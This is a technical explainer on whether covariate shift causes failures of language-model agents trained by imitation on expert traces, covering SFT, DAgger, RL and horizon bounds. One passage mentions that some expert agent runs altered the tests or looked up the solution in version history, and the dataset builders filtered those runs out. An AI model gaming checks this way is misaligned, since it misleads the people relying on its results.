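# Whether covariate shift explains the failures of language-model agents trained on expert traces

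## How agents are trained on expert traces, and what covariate shift means

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes or runs out of turns. Developers use such agents to repair software, search the web and do office work. They often train them by imitation. A stronger model or a person, called the expert, carries out many tasks while a program records everything, and the full record of one run is called an expert trace. Developers then train another model, called the student, to predict what the expert did at each point.

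Students usually end up worse than their experts, and a popular explanation is covariate shift, in which the student's own mistakes and habits lead it into situations that the traces never showed, where it does even worse. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, call this a fundamental limitation of imitation for agents that act over many turns. The idea predates language models and comes from research on robots and game-playing programs, where it has an exact definition and a theorem. How much it explains about language-model agents is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the student trains on and what the theorem assumes.

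### The agent's loop

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loop down compactly. A run begins with a task $x$. At turn $t$ the model produces an action $a_t$, typically some reasoning followed by a tool call. The environment executes the call and returns a response $o_t$, and the program appends both to the history. What the model conditions on at turn $t$, its state, is therefore

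$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The run ends when the agent gives a finishing command or reaches the turn limit, and a verifier then marks it as a success or a failure. The state contains the agent's earlier text, including its reasoning. A car's steering program usually works from the road in front of it and has no record of how it got there.

Software repair is a good example because unit tests can check whether a run succeeded. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an interface between language models and codebases, divides the work into localization (finding the faulty files and lines), editing and testing. Suppose a user reports that a library's date-reading function crashes on an empty string. A competent run might go as follows.

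1. The agent searches for the function's name. The environment lists two files: the current one, and an old copy that nothing uses any more.
2. It opens the current file and reads the function.
3. It writes a short script that reproduces the crash, and gets back an error message naming the file and line.
4. It edits the function to handle empty input.
5. It runs the script and the test suite again, and both pass.
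6. It submits the patch.

Now suppose the student opens the old copy at turn 2. It edits the wrong function and runs the script, which still crashes. The history now contains a useless edit, an error that the edit should have removed, and the student's confident statement that the bug is in this file. The error message names the right file, so a good next action still exists. An expert given this history would probably find it, but the student may not.

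Something close to this happened in a run that Lauffer and colleagues reproduce. Their student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. They then gave the expert the same history, changed only in formatting, without telling it that another model had written the earlier turns. The expert found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and resolved the issue.

### From recorded runs to a training loss

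Developers collect traces by running the expert on tasks with known tests. The standard method, as *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes it, is to sample several expert runs per task, test each final patch, and keep the whole run if the patch passes. *FailForge* (2026) reports a typical case, in which five runs of the model Kimi-K2.6 on each of 2,401 repair tasks produced at least one success on 1,569 of them, and the successful runs became the training set. The yield depends heavily on the expert. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that with two other experts, on tasks from the same collection, 70.2% and 64.7% of tasks contributed no trace. The expert could not solve these tasks, so the student gets the least data on the hardest work.

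A patch can also pass the tests even when the steps before it were poor. In the same study, 7.6% and 9.3% of the kept traces had reached the 100-turn limit without finishing normally but happened to pass the tests. The student learns to imitate those turns along with the good ones.

Researchers have not settled how strictly to filter traces. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Open-SWE-Traces*, collected 207,489 traces from two expert models in nine programming languages. They threw out runs that hit the turn limit, altered the tests, made malformed tool calls or looked up the solution in the project's version history, but they kept runs whose patch failed. Of the traces, 65,244 resolved their issue. When the student worked without written reasoning, it scored 57.1% on a multilingual repair benchmark after training on the full set and 49.6% after training on the resolved traces alone.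 They suggest that failed runs teach a model to navigate complex states, but the gain may also come from the amount of data, since the full set was about three times as large.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the opposite result. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on unfiltered traces cut its average score over five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.205, while filtered traces from the same number of queries raised it to 0.421. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ahmad and colleagues had already removed the malformed and unfinished runs. The failed runs that remained may be more useful for training than the ones they removed.

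Once the traces exist, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns every turn of every trace into a training example, with the state as input and the expert's action as the target. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert, $\pi_\theta$ for the student, and $d_E$ for the distribution of states, averaged over turns, that arises when the expert acts. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E,\; a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

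For each state in an expert's run, the training loss penalises the student according to how little probability it gave to the action the expert took. Developers usually exclude the environment's text from the loss, so that the student learns to write tool calls but not to predict their output. Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

The subscript $s \sim d_E$ in the formula means that every state in the average comes from an expert's run. If no expert ever edited the old copy of the date function, the loss doesn't depend on what the student would do after editing it. Expert traces do contain some mistakes and repairs, because a run in which the expert slipped and recovered can still pass the tests. But they contain only the mistakes that experts make, and only as often as experts make them.

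SFT alone can improve an agent substantially. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on their traces and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repair tasks, from 51.6% to 61.7%. In their comparison, the two experts scored 72.0% and 80.2%. Covariate shift might explain a gap like this, but the student's much smaller size is another obvious candidate.

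### Where imitation sits in current training

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert actions. It trains the student on its own runs, so all the training states come from the student. It makes the actions in a run more likely if the run earns a reward (for example, for a patch that passes the tests) and less likely if it does not.

Most strong agents are now trained with both SFT and RL. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Agent training began with a short SFT phase to establish the format of responses and tool calls and to seed reasoning behaviour. The traces came from an earlier version of Reflection's model and were filtered for correctness and quality. The RL phase that followed was far larger, with more than 100 million runs on nearly a million tasks over four weeks. On a benchmark of long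 repair tasks, the RL checkpoints outscored the SFT checkpoint at comparable output lengths.

Agents are commonly trained by imitation (SFT) first and RL second. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, reports this order in the published recipes of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and DeepSeek-R1 goes through both stages twice. The recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds a stage between SFT and RL called on-policy distillation, in which the student generates runs and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token in the states the student reached.

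Expert traces are now also used before SFT. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) add them to midtraining, a long phase between general pretraining and SFT. Traces made up about a tenth of the midtraining mixture but accounted for most of the gain that remained after SFT. The researchers introduce traces at this stage partly because very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

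Leading commercial agents go through imitation, RL and often distillation on their own runs, so their failures are weak evidence about imitation. The cleanest tests use students trained only with SFT, which are mostly small open models in research papers. Beam's choice of expert also makes diagnosis harder, because a model that imitates its own predecessor probably reaches states much like those in its traces, and should have less covariate shift than a small model copying a large one.

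### What covariate shift is

In statistics, covariates are the inputs to a predictor. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, while the right output for each input stays the same. An agent's inputs are states. In training they come from $d_E$, and in use they come from $d_\theta$, the distribution that arises when the student acts. An off-expert state is one that the student reaches but the expert rarely or never does, such as the history with the useless edit in the old date file.

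Because a state is a whole history, almost every state an agent meets is new in some detail, even on a flawless run. "Rarely or never" must therefore refer to kinds of history that the expert was unlikely to produce, and which histories count as the same kind depends on how the agent generalises. This makes the concept less precise for language models than for the small, countable state spaces in which theorists usually prove their results.

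Lauffer and colleagues point out that shift can come from the codebase, which the student may have left in an unusual state, and from the student's own text, which stays in the history. The student's text can cause shift even when the student makes no mistakes. For example, if it makes the same edits as the expert but explains them more clumsily or reads files in smaller pieces, its history already differs somewhat from the expert's distribution.

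A change in the right action for a given state is a different problem from covariate shift. Suppose the library's maintainers decide that an empty date must raise a particular error instead of returning nothing, but don't record the decision anywhere the agent can see. The report and the code look the same as before, but the right patch has changed. The student's old answer is now wrong, even in states the traces covered densely. Correcting it would take new answers for those states, since training on a wider range of states would not help.

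Covariate shift can also come from outside the student. Ahmad and colleagues trained agents in one harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and ran them in another, and scores fell by 0.7 to 4.6 points. From the first turn, the histories differed from those in training, whatever the student did. The explanation examined here concerns shift that the student causes, because only that kind can compound: a mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, which makes the next mistake more likely.

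### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on this feedback. Let $T$ be the horizon, the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate, meaning the probability that it departs from the expert's action, averaged over the expert's states. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

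$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the reasoning in its plainest form. Suppose the student errs at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and "gets lost thereafter", so that it pays the full cost for that step and all the remaining ones, $T - t + 1$ in total. The expected cost is then at most

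$$T\varepsilon_1 + (T-1)\varepsilon_2 + \cdots + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; T(\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_T) \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the student can make its first error, and the other is the number of steps that can go wrong as a result. The assumption that the student never recovers seems pessimistic, but the training loss can't rule it out, because a low error rate on the expert's states doesn't limit the error rate on other states.

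Some problems reach this rate of growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But the bound describes the worst case, and researchers have since found conditions under which imitation does much better.

A student with a 1% error rate per step on a 50-step task makes 0.5 errors per run on average if its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake doesn't make the next step harder. In that case, $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%, of its runs contain no error. If the first error instead ruins every later step, step $t$ goes wrong with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, the chance that an error has occurred by that step. Adding this up over 50 steps gives about 10.9 lost steps per run, including the step with the original error, compared with the 25 allowed by the bound.

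| Error rate of 1% per step | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no error | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Average errors per run, if errors stay independent | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average lost steps per run, if the first error ruins the rest | 10.9 | 37.2 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of independent errors but multiplies the lost steps by 3.4. A hundred steps is a realistic length, because the traces in Ahmad and colleagues' collection average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the expert and the harness.

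For this student, covariate shift can add at most the difference between 0.5 and 10.9 errors. The 0.5 arises without any shift, because a constant error rate adds up over the steps. Errors compound in the proper sense only in the second case, where earlier errors make later ones more likely. Real agents presumably fall between the two, with an error rate that rises after a mistake but stays below 100%.

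The share of flawless runs is the same under both assumptions, because it depends only on when the first error occurs. If any error fails the task, the student succeeds 60.5% of the time at 50 steps and 36.6% at 100, with or without covariate shift. So a success rate that falls as tasks get longer does not, on its own, show that errors compound. Showing that requires looking at what the agent does after its first mistake.

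### DAgger

If the student fails because its training data lacks the states its own actions lead to, an obvious remedy is to add those states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". DAgger first trains a student on expert traces. It then runs the student, records the states the student reaches, and collects the action the expert would take in each. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new student on the whole collection, and repeats. In the date example, the expert would receive the history with the useless edit, and its answer (undo the edit, open the file that the error message names) would become a training target. Data from states the student reached by itself are called on-policy data.

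The gain in theory depends on how much damage one mistake does. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the student's error rate on its own states. Ross and colleagues compare the expert's run with the student's by handing over one step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$, and only when the two disagree, so over $T$ steps

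$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon.$$

When the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the number of steps lost grows in proportion to the horizon. If a repair takes three steps, the student with the 1% error rate loses at most $3 \times 50 \times 0.01 = 1.5$ steps per run. When mistakes are permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. For example, no expert's advice would rescue an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file or submitted the wrong patch. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm that queries the expert can outperform plain behaviour cloning, though they add that this need not hold for the more structured problems people meet in practice.

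The calculation also slightly overstates DAgger's benefit by keeping the error rate at 1%. The student's own states are messier and more varied than the expert's, and a student of limited ability may not be able to get its error rate that low on them.

DAgger is more practical for language models than it was in robotics, where the expert was often a person who had to say what they would do in a situation they had not steered into. With language models, the expert can be another model, which can label thousands of such situations. Li and colleagues choose at random, at each turn, whether the student or the expert acts, and always record the action the expert would take. Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin and the expert finish, so tests can still be used to filter the completed runs. Experiments are needed to show whether either method fixes the failures of real agents.

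Li and colleagues also line up the training methods by whose states and whose actions each one uses:

| Method | States come from | Actions to learn from | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | the expert | the expert's | equal |
| DAgger | a mixture that moves towards the student | the expert's | equal |
| RL | the student | the student's | depends on reward |

Switching from SFT to DAgger changes only the states, while switching from SFT to RL changes the states, the actions and the weights. If RL outperforms SFT, that result alone does not show which of the three changes caused the improvement.

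## The case that agents fail by drifting into unfamiliar states

*Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, contains an early statement of this view, prompted by a puzzling result. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on successful runs by two much larger models. The tasks came from WorkArena, a benchmark of office work in a web browser, such as filling in forms and ordering laptops. For each of several learning rates, they measured how much probability the fine-tuned model gave to expert traces and how many tasks it completed. On new versions of tasks from the training set, the learning rate that led to the worst predictions of expert traces also led to the most completed tasks.

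Caccia and colleagues proposed two causes, "off-policy bias" (another name for covariate shift) and damage from fine-tuning to reasoning abilities learned in pretraining. The individual runs they examined support the second better. On tasks left out of training, the student did best after 5,120 examples. By 10,240, it had stopped writing out its reasoning. When the task was to change the current user, it began every run by clicking an element called a324, which appears in the prompt only to show how to format an answer. The history at that point contained nothing the student had written, so its own drift can't have caused the mistake.

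### The argument from the agent's loop

The stronger argument is that the student writes much of its own state. Web pages are long, so the web agent in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps only the latest page in its context, along with all its own past reasoning, plans, notes and actions. If it writes vaguer plans than the expert did, it bases every later decision on those vaguer plans.

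Imitation training does not remove all differences in style and approach between student and expert, and these differences shift the state even when the student makes no mistake. Ishmam and Marino had an expert rewrite the failed steps of a student that had already trained on the expert's traces. They then measured the perplexity of the rewrites, which is higher when the student assigns lower probability to the tokens. The rewrites had several times the perplexity of the student's own text. The ratio reached about ten for the reasoning but was much lower for the actions. So the student still reasoned differently from the expert after training, and that reasoning goes into the history. The measurement also shows that wording can differ a great deal where decisions differ much less.

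Few of the successful runs that developers keep begin badly, so these runs contain few examples of recovery. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle in supervised fine-tuning itself. After each step, the next training input contains what the expert wrote, whatever the student would have written, so the student never has to deal with its own wrong prediction. The paper concludes that "the model never learns to recover from failure". "Never" is too strong, since expert traces include some recoveries, though only from the kinds of trouble that experts get into.

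In the run that an expert rescued after 29 turns, the student was working on a configuration-file checker that wrongly rejected a list of files to ignore. The student paged through the same few files, mostly fifty lines at a time. It had read one file three times and was on its third reading of another when the expert took over. The expert finished that reading and then identified the fault, in lines the student had opened at least twice. The code accepted a single piece of text where it should also have accepted a list. An expert would rarely read a file three times without trying anything, so its traces probably contain few examples of how to get out of such a loop. Such loops are common. When Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student, it attributed 58% of the runs that ended without a patch to loops.

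Li and colleagues make the same argument about software repair in general. But the rescue doesn't show whether the student would have spotted the fault given a clean history.

### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues set out to measure how far students stray. They took 10 repair tasks at random and generated 50 runs per model, for the expert (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and for two students with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on its traces. For each turn, a separate embedding model converted the history so far into a point with 4,096 coordinates, placing texts with similar content near each other. The researchers then drew groups of ten runs, fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each group's points, and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups. For Gaussians with means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$, its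 square is

$$\lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term measures how far apart the two centres are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. The distance is zero when the Gaussians are identical.

For both students, the distance dipped until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. The distance between groups of expert runs, measured as a baseline, stayed close to zero, so the rise doesn't simply reflect the way any set of runs spreads out over time.

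Student and expert histories probably do grow apart, but the size and exact shape of the curve are less certain. The Gaussians are very rough because they were fitted to ten points each. Ten points vary in at most nine independent directions, while a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free entries. The expert baseline has the same weakness but stayed low, so sampling noise alone can't explain the gap. Lauffer and colleagues found a similar trend with another measure of divergence, but it used the same Gaussians and so adds little independent support.

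Comparing the expert with itself also provides a weak baseline. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, where a model makes nearly the same choices every time, so the expert's runs were bound to resemble each other. An equally good expert from another company would be a more informative comparison. Its histories would probably also lie far from Claude's, even though it had not failed. Runs also end at different turns, so the late part of the curve covers only those still going, and a student's longest runs probably include many of its worst.

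Another result counts against treating distance from the expert as a measure of harm. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer notes that the two students diverged from the expert by very similar amounts. Yet on SWE-bench Verified the smaller one resolves 15.2% of issues and the larger one 36.4%. A defender of the drift view can reply that the larger student copes better with the same amount of drift. That may be true, but then the students differ in how well they act in unfamiliar states, which distance does not measure.

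Li and colleagues compared behaviour instead of text. They ran a 4-billion-parameter student once on each of 100 tasks. In the states it reached, they compared its probabilities for the next token with the expert's, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

The divergence is the average, over tokens the student would write, of the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the expert's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the expert. During SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. If the logarithms are natural, the student at first gave its own tokens about 31% more probability than the expert did, as a geometric average,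 then 11% more, then 13% more.

Li and colleagues read the rebound in divergence as a sign that expert traces fail to cover the states the student reaches. Ordinary overfitting would also produce it. The SFT student trained on 684 traces three times, and repeating a small dataset can make a model overconfident everywhere, including in the expert's states. Measuring the same divergence in expert states would help distinguish the two explanations. If it rose there too, the rebound would have little to do with drift. The practical effect was small, with the SFT student falling from a peak of 20 solved tasks to 19 on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified.

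Studies disagree about whether the student diverges further from the expert with each turn. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the divergence rises with each turn in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the expert assigns steadily lower probability to the student's text as a run goes on, and that longer training does not help. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no change over the first 13 turns of simulated retail customer-service tasks.

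The format of the history may explain part of the disagreement. The students in Gui and colleagues' tasks used a prompt format that deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. If a student's style differs most in its reasoning, as Ishmam and Marino's measurements suggest, deleting that reasoning would remove much of the accumulated difference. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differ.

All these comparisons also depend on the expert's probabilities being a good standard in states the expert would rarely reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rising divergence could mean either that the student imitates the expert poorly or that the expert has become uncertain in an unfamiliar state.

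### What "unfamiliar" means for a text history

It is more useful to define "unfamiliar" in terms of the student's errors than as "absent from the traces", which would include almost every long history because almost all of them are new in some detail.

Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the student acts wrongly in state $s$. Its average error rate in use splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}[e(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}[e(s)] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}[e(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}[e(s)]\Big).$$

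SFT aims to reduce the first part, the error rate in the expert's states. The bracket is the extra error from acting in the student's own states, which is large according to the drift view. It can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For long text histories that distance is almost always close to 1, so the limit rules out very little. If the student errs equally often everywhere, the bracket is zero however far apart the distributions are. It can also be negative. For example, a student that runs the tests after every small edit takes more steps than the expert but may find each one easier.

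The size of the bracket depends on what the student learned from the traces. The student that opened the old copy of the date file and edited the wrong function may have learned to open whichever file is named in the error message, a rule that works just as well after a useless edit. Or it may have learned to keep working on the file it opened first, which fails once it has opened the wrong one. Both rules fit the expert traces almost equally well, because experts usually open the right file first.

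For this argument, a state counts as unfamiliar if the student's learned rule works worse there than in the expert's states. The claim that agents fail in unfamiliar states can then easily become circular, because unfamiliar states are defined as the ones where agents do worse. To avoid this, researchers have to sort the states by some independent feature, such as who produced them, before they look at the error rates.

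### Four predictions

If drift is a main cause of failure, four things should be true of a student trained only on expert traces.

1. It makes more errors in its own states than in expert states of equal length.
2. It recovers when someone places it on an expert's path.
3. It gains more from expert answers in its own states than from an equal amount of further expert traces.
4. Its failures are concentrated after a first mistake.

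To test the first prediction, researchers could stop student and expert runs of the same tasks at turn 20, let the student choose the next action in both, and compare its error rates. If the student's main problem is handling long histories, the rates should be about equal because the histories are the same length. They should also be about equal if the student lacks capability, provided the decisions are equally hard. But the student's states may be harder for anybody, as when a codebase is half-broken, so researchers should test the expert in both sets of states too. Suppose the student errs 15 percentage points more often in its own states than in the expert's, and the expert errs 7 points more often in the student's states than in its own. Only the remaining 8 points look specific to the student. Li and colleagues measured divergence only in student states, so their measurement can't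 supply this comparison.

Scoring actions is also awkward, because counting every departure from the expert as an error would penalise good alternatives. A better method, though it takes more work, is to let the expert finish the run after each candidate action and measure how often the tests pass.

Wang and colleagues already place students on an expert's path, although they do it for training. The student takes over near the end of a successful expert run, then at earlier and earlier points. A late handover would be a poor test of drift, because the expert has usually done the hard part by then and even a student that lacked ability would improve. In the configuration-file run, a better test would hand over just before the diagnosis, when the file has been read once and nothing else has been tried. If the student still couldn't name the fault, that would suggest it lacked the skill, but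 if it named the fault there and missed it after 29 turns of its own, that would be a good example of harm from drift.

A fairly clean example of how to test the third prediction comes from outside language models. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a scripted player of a shooting game. In the states it reached by itself, the network disagreed with the script on 22.7% of decisions. Retraining with the script's answers in such states cut this to 14.9%. To check whether any gain came just from having more data, they instead added the same number of states from the script's own games, and the network's shooting accuracy did not improve as much.

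Even a matched comparison can make the drift view look stronger than it is. A student's own runs expose its weak points, so answers given there may teach it more, even if no error ever made another more likely. Researchers could control for this by adding a third group of examples, drawn from expert states in which the student does especially badly.

Gui and colleagues offer some evidence on the fourth prediction. In 267 failed tasks, they found the first action that departed from the benchmark's reference solution and aligned the runs at that point. After correction for turn number, the probability the expert assigned to the student's text was steady or slightly raised before the mistake and lower afterwards. Because the decline followed the mistake rather than the length of the run, it favours drift over the view that long histories are the problem. But the effect was small, at about 0.3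 standard deviations, so the distributions before and after would overlap by nearly 90% if both were roughly normal. The probability the expert assigned to the text is also only indirectly related to how often the student went wrong.

Errors can also cluster without causing each other. Suppose the student errs on 1% of steps in half of all tasks and 5% in the other half, and errors within a task are independent. Its overall error rate is 3%, but after an error on the first step, its error rate on the second is 4.3%, because a student that has just erred is probably working on a hard task. In pooled runs, mistakes would therefore appear to lead to more mistakes. Comparing runs of the same task removes only some of this effect, because a task can start easy and end hard. Planting a mistake in an otherwise unchanged history is a better test, because the researcher then decides which runs contain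 the error.

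## The argument that imitation need not compound errors

Much of the support for the drift view comes from the theorem that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the horizon. Li and colleagues and Ishmam and Marino both cite it when they argue for training agents on the states they reach themselves. But in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that under fairly natural conditions the number of traces a student needs does not grow with the horizon.

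### The theorem

Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, meaning all the behaviours the student could end up with (for a neural network, one for each setting of its weights), and let $|\Pi|$ be its size. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can earn, which is 1 for an agent that simply passes or fails. The student trains with the log loss, the ordinary SFT loss, on $n$ traces from a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose also that $\Pi$ contains the expert, a condition called realizability. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

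$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The older analysis of behaviour cloning has an extra factor of the horizon $T$. Up to a constant, it gives

$$R\,T\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a pass-or-fail task and a class of a million policies, the new bound requires about 1,400 traces to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, regardless of the task's length. With the same constant and logarithm, the older bound requires 70,000 traces for a 50-step task and 140,000 for a 100-step task.

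The new bound can still depend on the horizon through its other terms. If every step earns its own reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly in $T$, while the older one grows quadratically. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$. Transformers use the same weights at every step, so they avoid this second dependence.

The formula is useful for how it scales, but much less so for the numbers it produces. A network with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class with $\log|\Pi|$ of about 44 billion. The bound would therefore require trillions of traces, whereas Li and colleagues trained a student of that size on 684. Presumably only a tiny part of that class is relevant after pretraining, but the theorem provides no way to measure that part.

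### Why drift is already counted

The proof starts from a fact about the SFT loss. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the student's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the responses. The environment's part does not depend on the student. Minimising the summed log loss therefore picks the policy under which the recorded traces, taken whole, are most likely. A standard result on maximum likelihood then limits the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and the expert's distributions over whole traces:

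$$D_H^2(P_\theta, P_E) = \int \big(\sqrt{p_\theta} - \sqrt{p_E}\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. $P_\theta$ is the distribution of traces the student produces when it acts, so it already includes every strange state that the student's mistakes lead to.

Next, let $\rho$ be the probability that student and expert disagree at least once during a run. Until they first disagree, they have taken the same actions and received the same responses. So $\rho$ is the same whether the student or the expert is acting, and a student that rarely departs from the expert in the expert's runs also rarely departs in its own. This argument therefore avoids the factor of $T$ that the older analysis added when it switched from the expert's states to the student's.

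For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most $4D_H^2$. The student can lose at most $R$ in a run, so its shortfall is at most $R\rho$. Combining these two bounds gives the theorem. The second bound allows for a student that loses everything after its first departure from the expert, so it is as pessimistic as the original quadratic argument.

The chance of at least one error does not grow with the number of steps, because longer traces also give the student more chances to be corrected in training. For example, a candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a tenth of runs would match all of 100 expert traces with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, whether a run has 10 steps or 1,000.

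The two theorems are therefore compatible. The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues ask how small that rate becomes after training on $n$ traces. If $\rho$ is 10% and errors are independent across steps, the error rate per step is 0.21% on 50-step tasks and 0.11% on 100-step tasks.

A low average error per step does not by itself guarantee success on the whole task. If every run passes through the same 100 situations and a student always fails in exactly one of them, its average error is 1%, but it fails every run. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove that average single-step accuracy cannot give a horizon-free guarantee for the whole task.

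### What queries to the expert can add

Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on methods like DAgger. For any horizon $T$ and any number of traces $n$, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm falls short of the expert by at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it can query the expert in states it chooses. Behaviour cloning already achieves that rate when each step earns a reward, so queries cannot improve on the rate without further assumptions about the policy class.

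This holds even when mistakes are easy to repair, which was supposed to be DAgger's best case. DAgger's guarantee measures recoverability by $u$, the largest cost of a single wrong action. Suppose an expert taking over at some point in the task would succeed 90% of the time. If the student edits the wrong function there, the expert can revert the edit and still succeed perhaps 88% of the time, so the mistake has a cost of 0.02. If the student deletes the only copy of a file the task depends on, the expert never succeeds, and the mistake has a cost of 0.9.

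Since $u$ is a maximum over all states and actions, one irreversible action is enough to make it large. Most repair agents can submit an unfinished patch at any turn, so their $u$ is close to the expert's success rate even if every edit is reversible. An average over the mistakes a student actually makes would be more informative.

DAgger's guarantee for a deterministic expert is proportional to $uT\log|\Pi|/n$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can lower the expected reward. On a pass-or-fail task with 100 steps, ignoring constants, this is better than the guarantee for behaviour cloning only if no single mistake lowers the chance of success by more than one percentage point. DAgger does have an advantage over behaviour cloning when a policy has separate parameters for each step, but few modern agents have them.

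These comparisons count traces, and a DAgger trace needs an expert answer at every step. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts individual answers instead. Its method asks the expert about one randomly chosen state per run. Its guarantee is better than behaviour cloning's when $C$, the cost of such an answer relative to one step of an ordinary expert trace, is well below $R/u$. On a pass-or-fail task with $u = 0.02$, $R/u$ is 50, so an answer could cost many times as much as a step and still be worthwhile. With $u = 0.9$, $R/u$ is about 1.1 and the advantage disappears. On simulated walking robots with 1,000-step runs, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states.

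### Experiments that vary the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on students with the same architecture as the expert, so that realizability held. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon. On Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, the student's shortfall was about the same in runs of 50 and 500 steps. On the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

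In the text task, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. For a fixed number of traces, its shortfall grew with the length of the string. The paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of the horizon, which overstates the results reported later. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and therefore a larger policy class. In support, they show that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also grew with length.

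The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theorem less useful for agents, because long repair tasks probably also require more skill than short ones. The number of traces needed would then grow with task length, even though $T$ doesn't appear in the formula.

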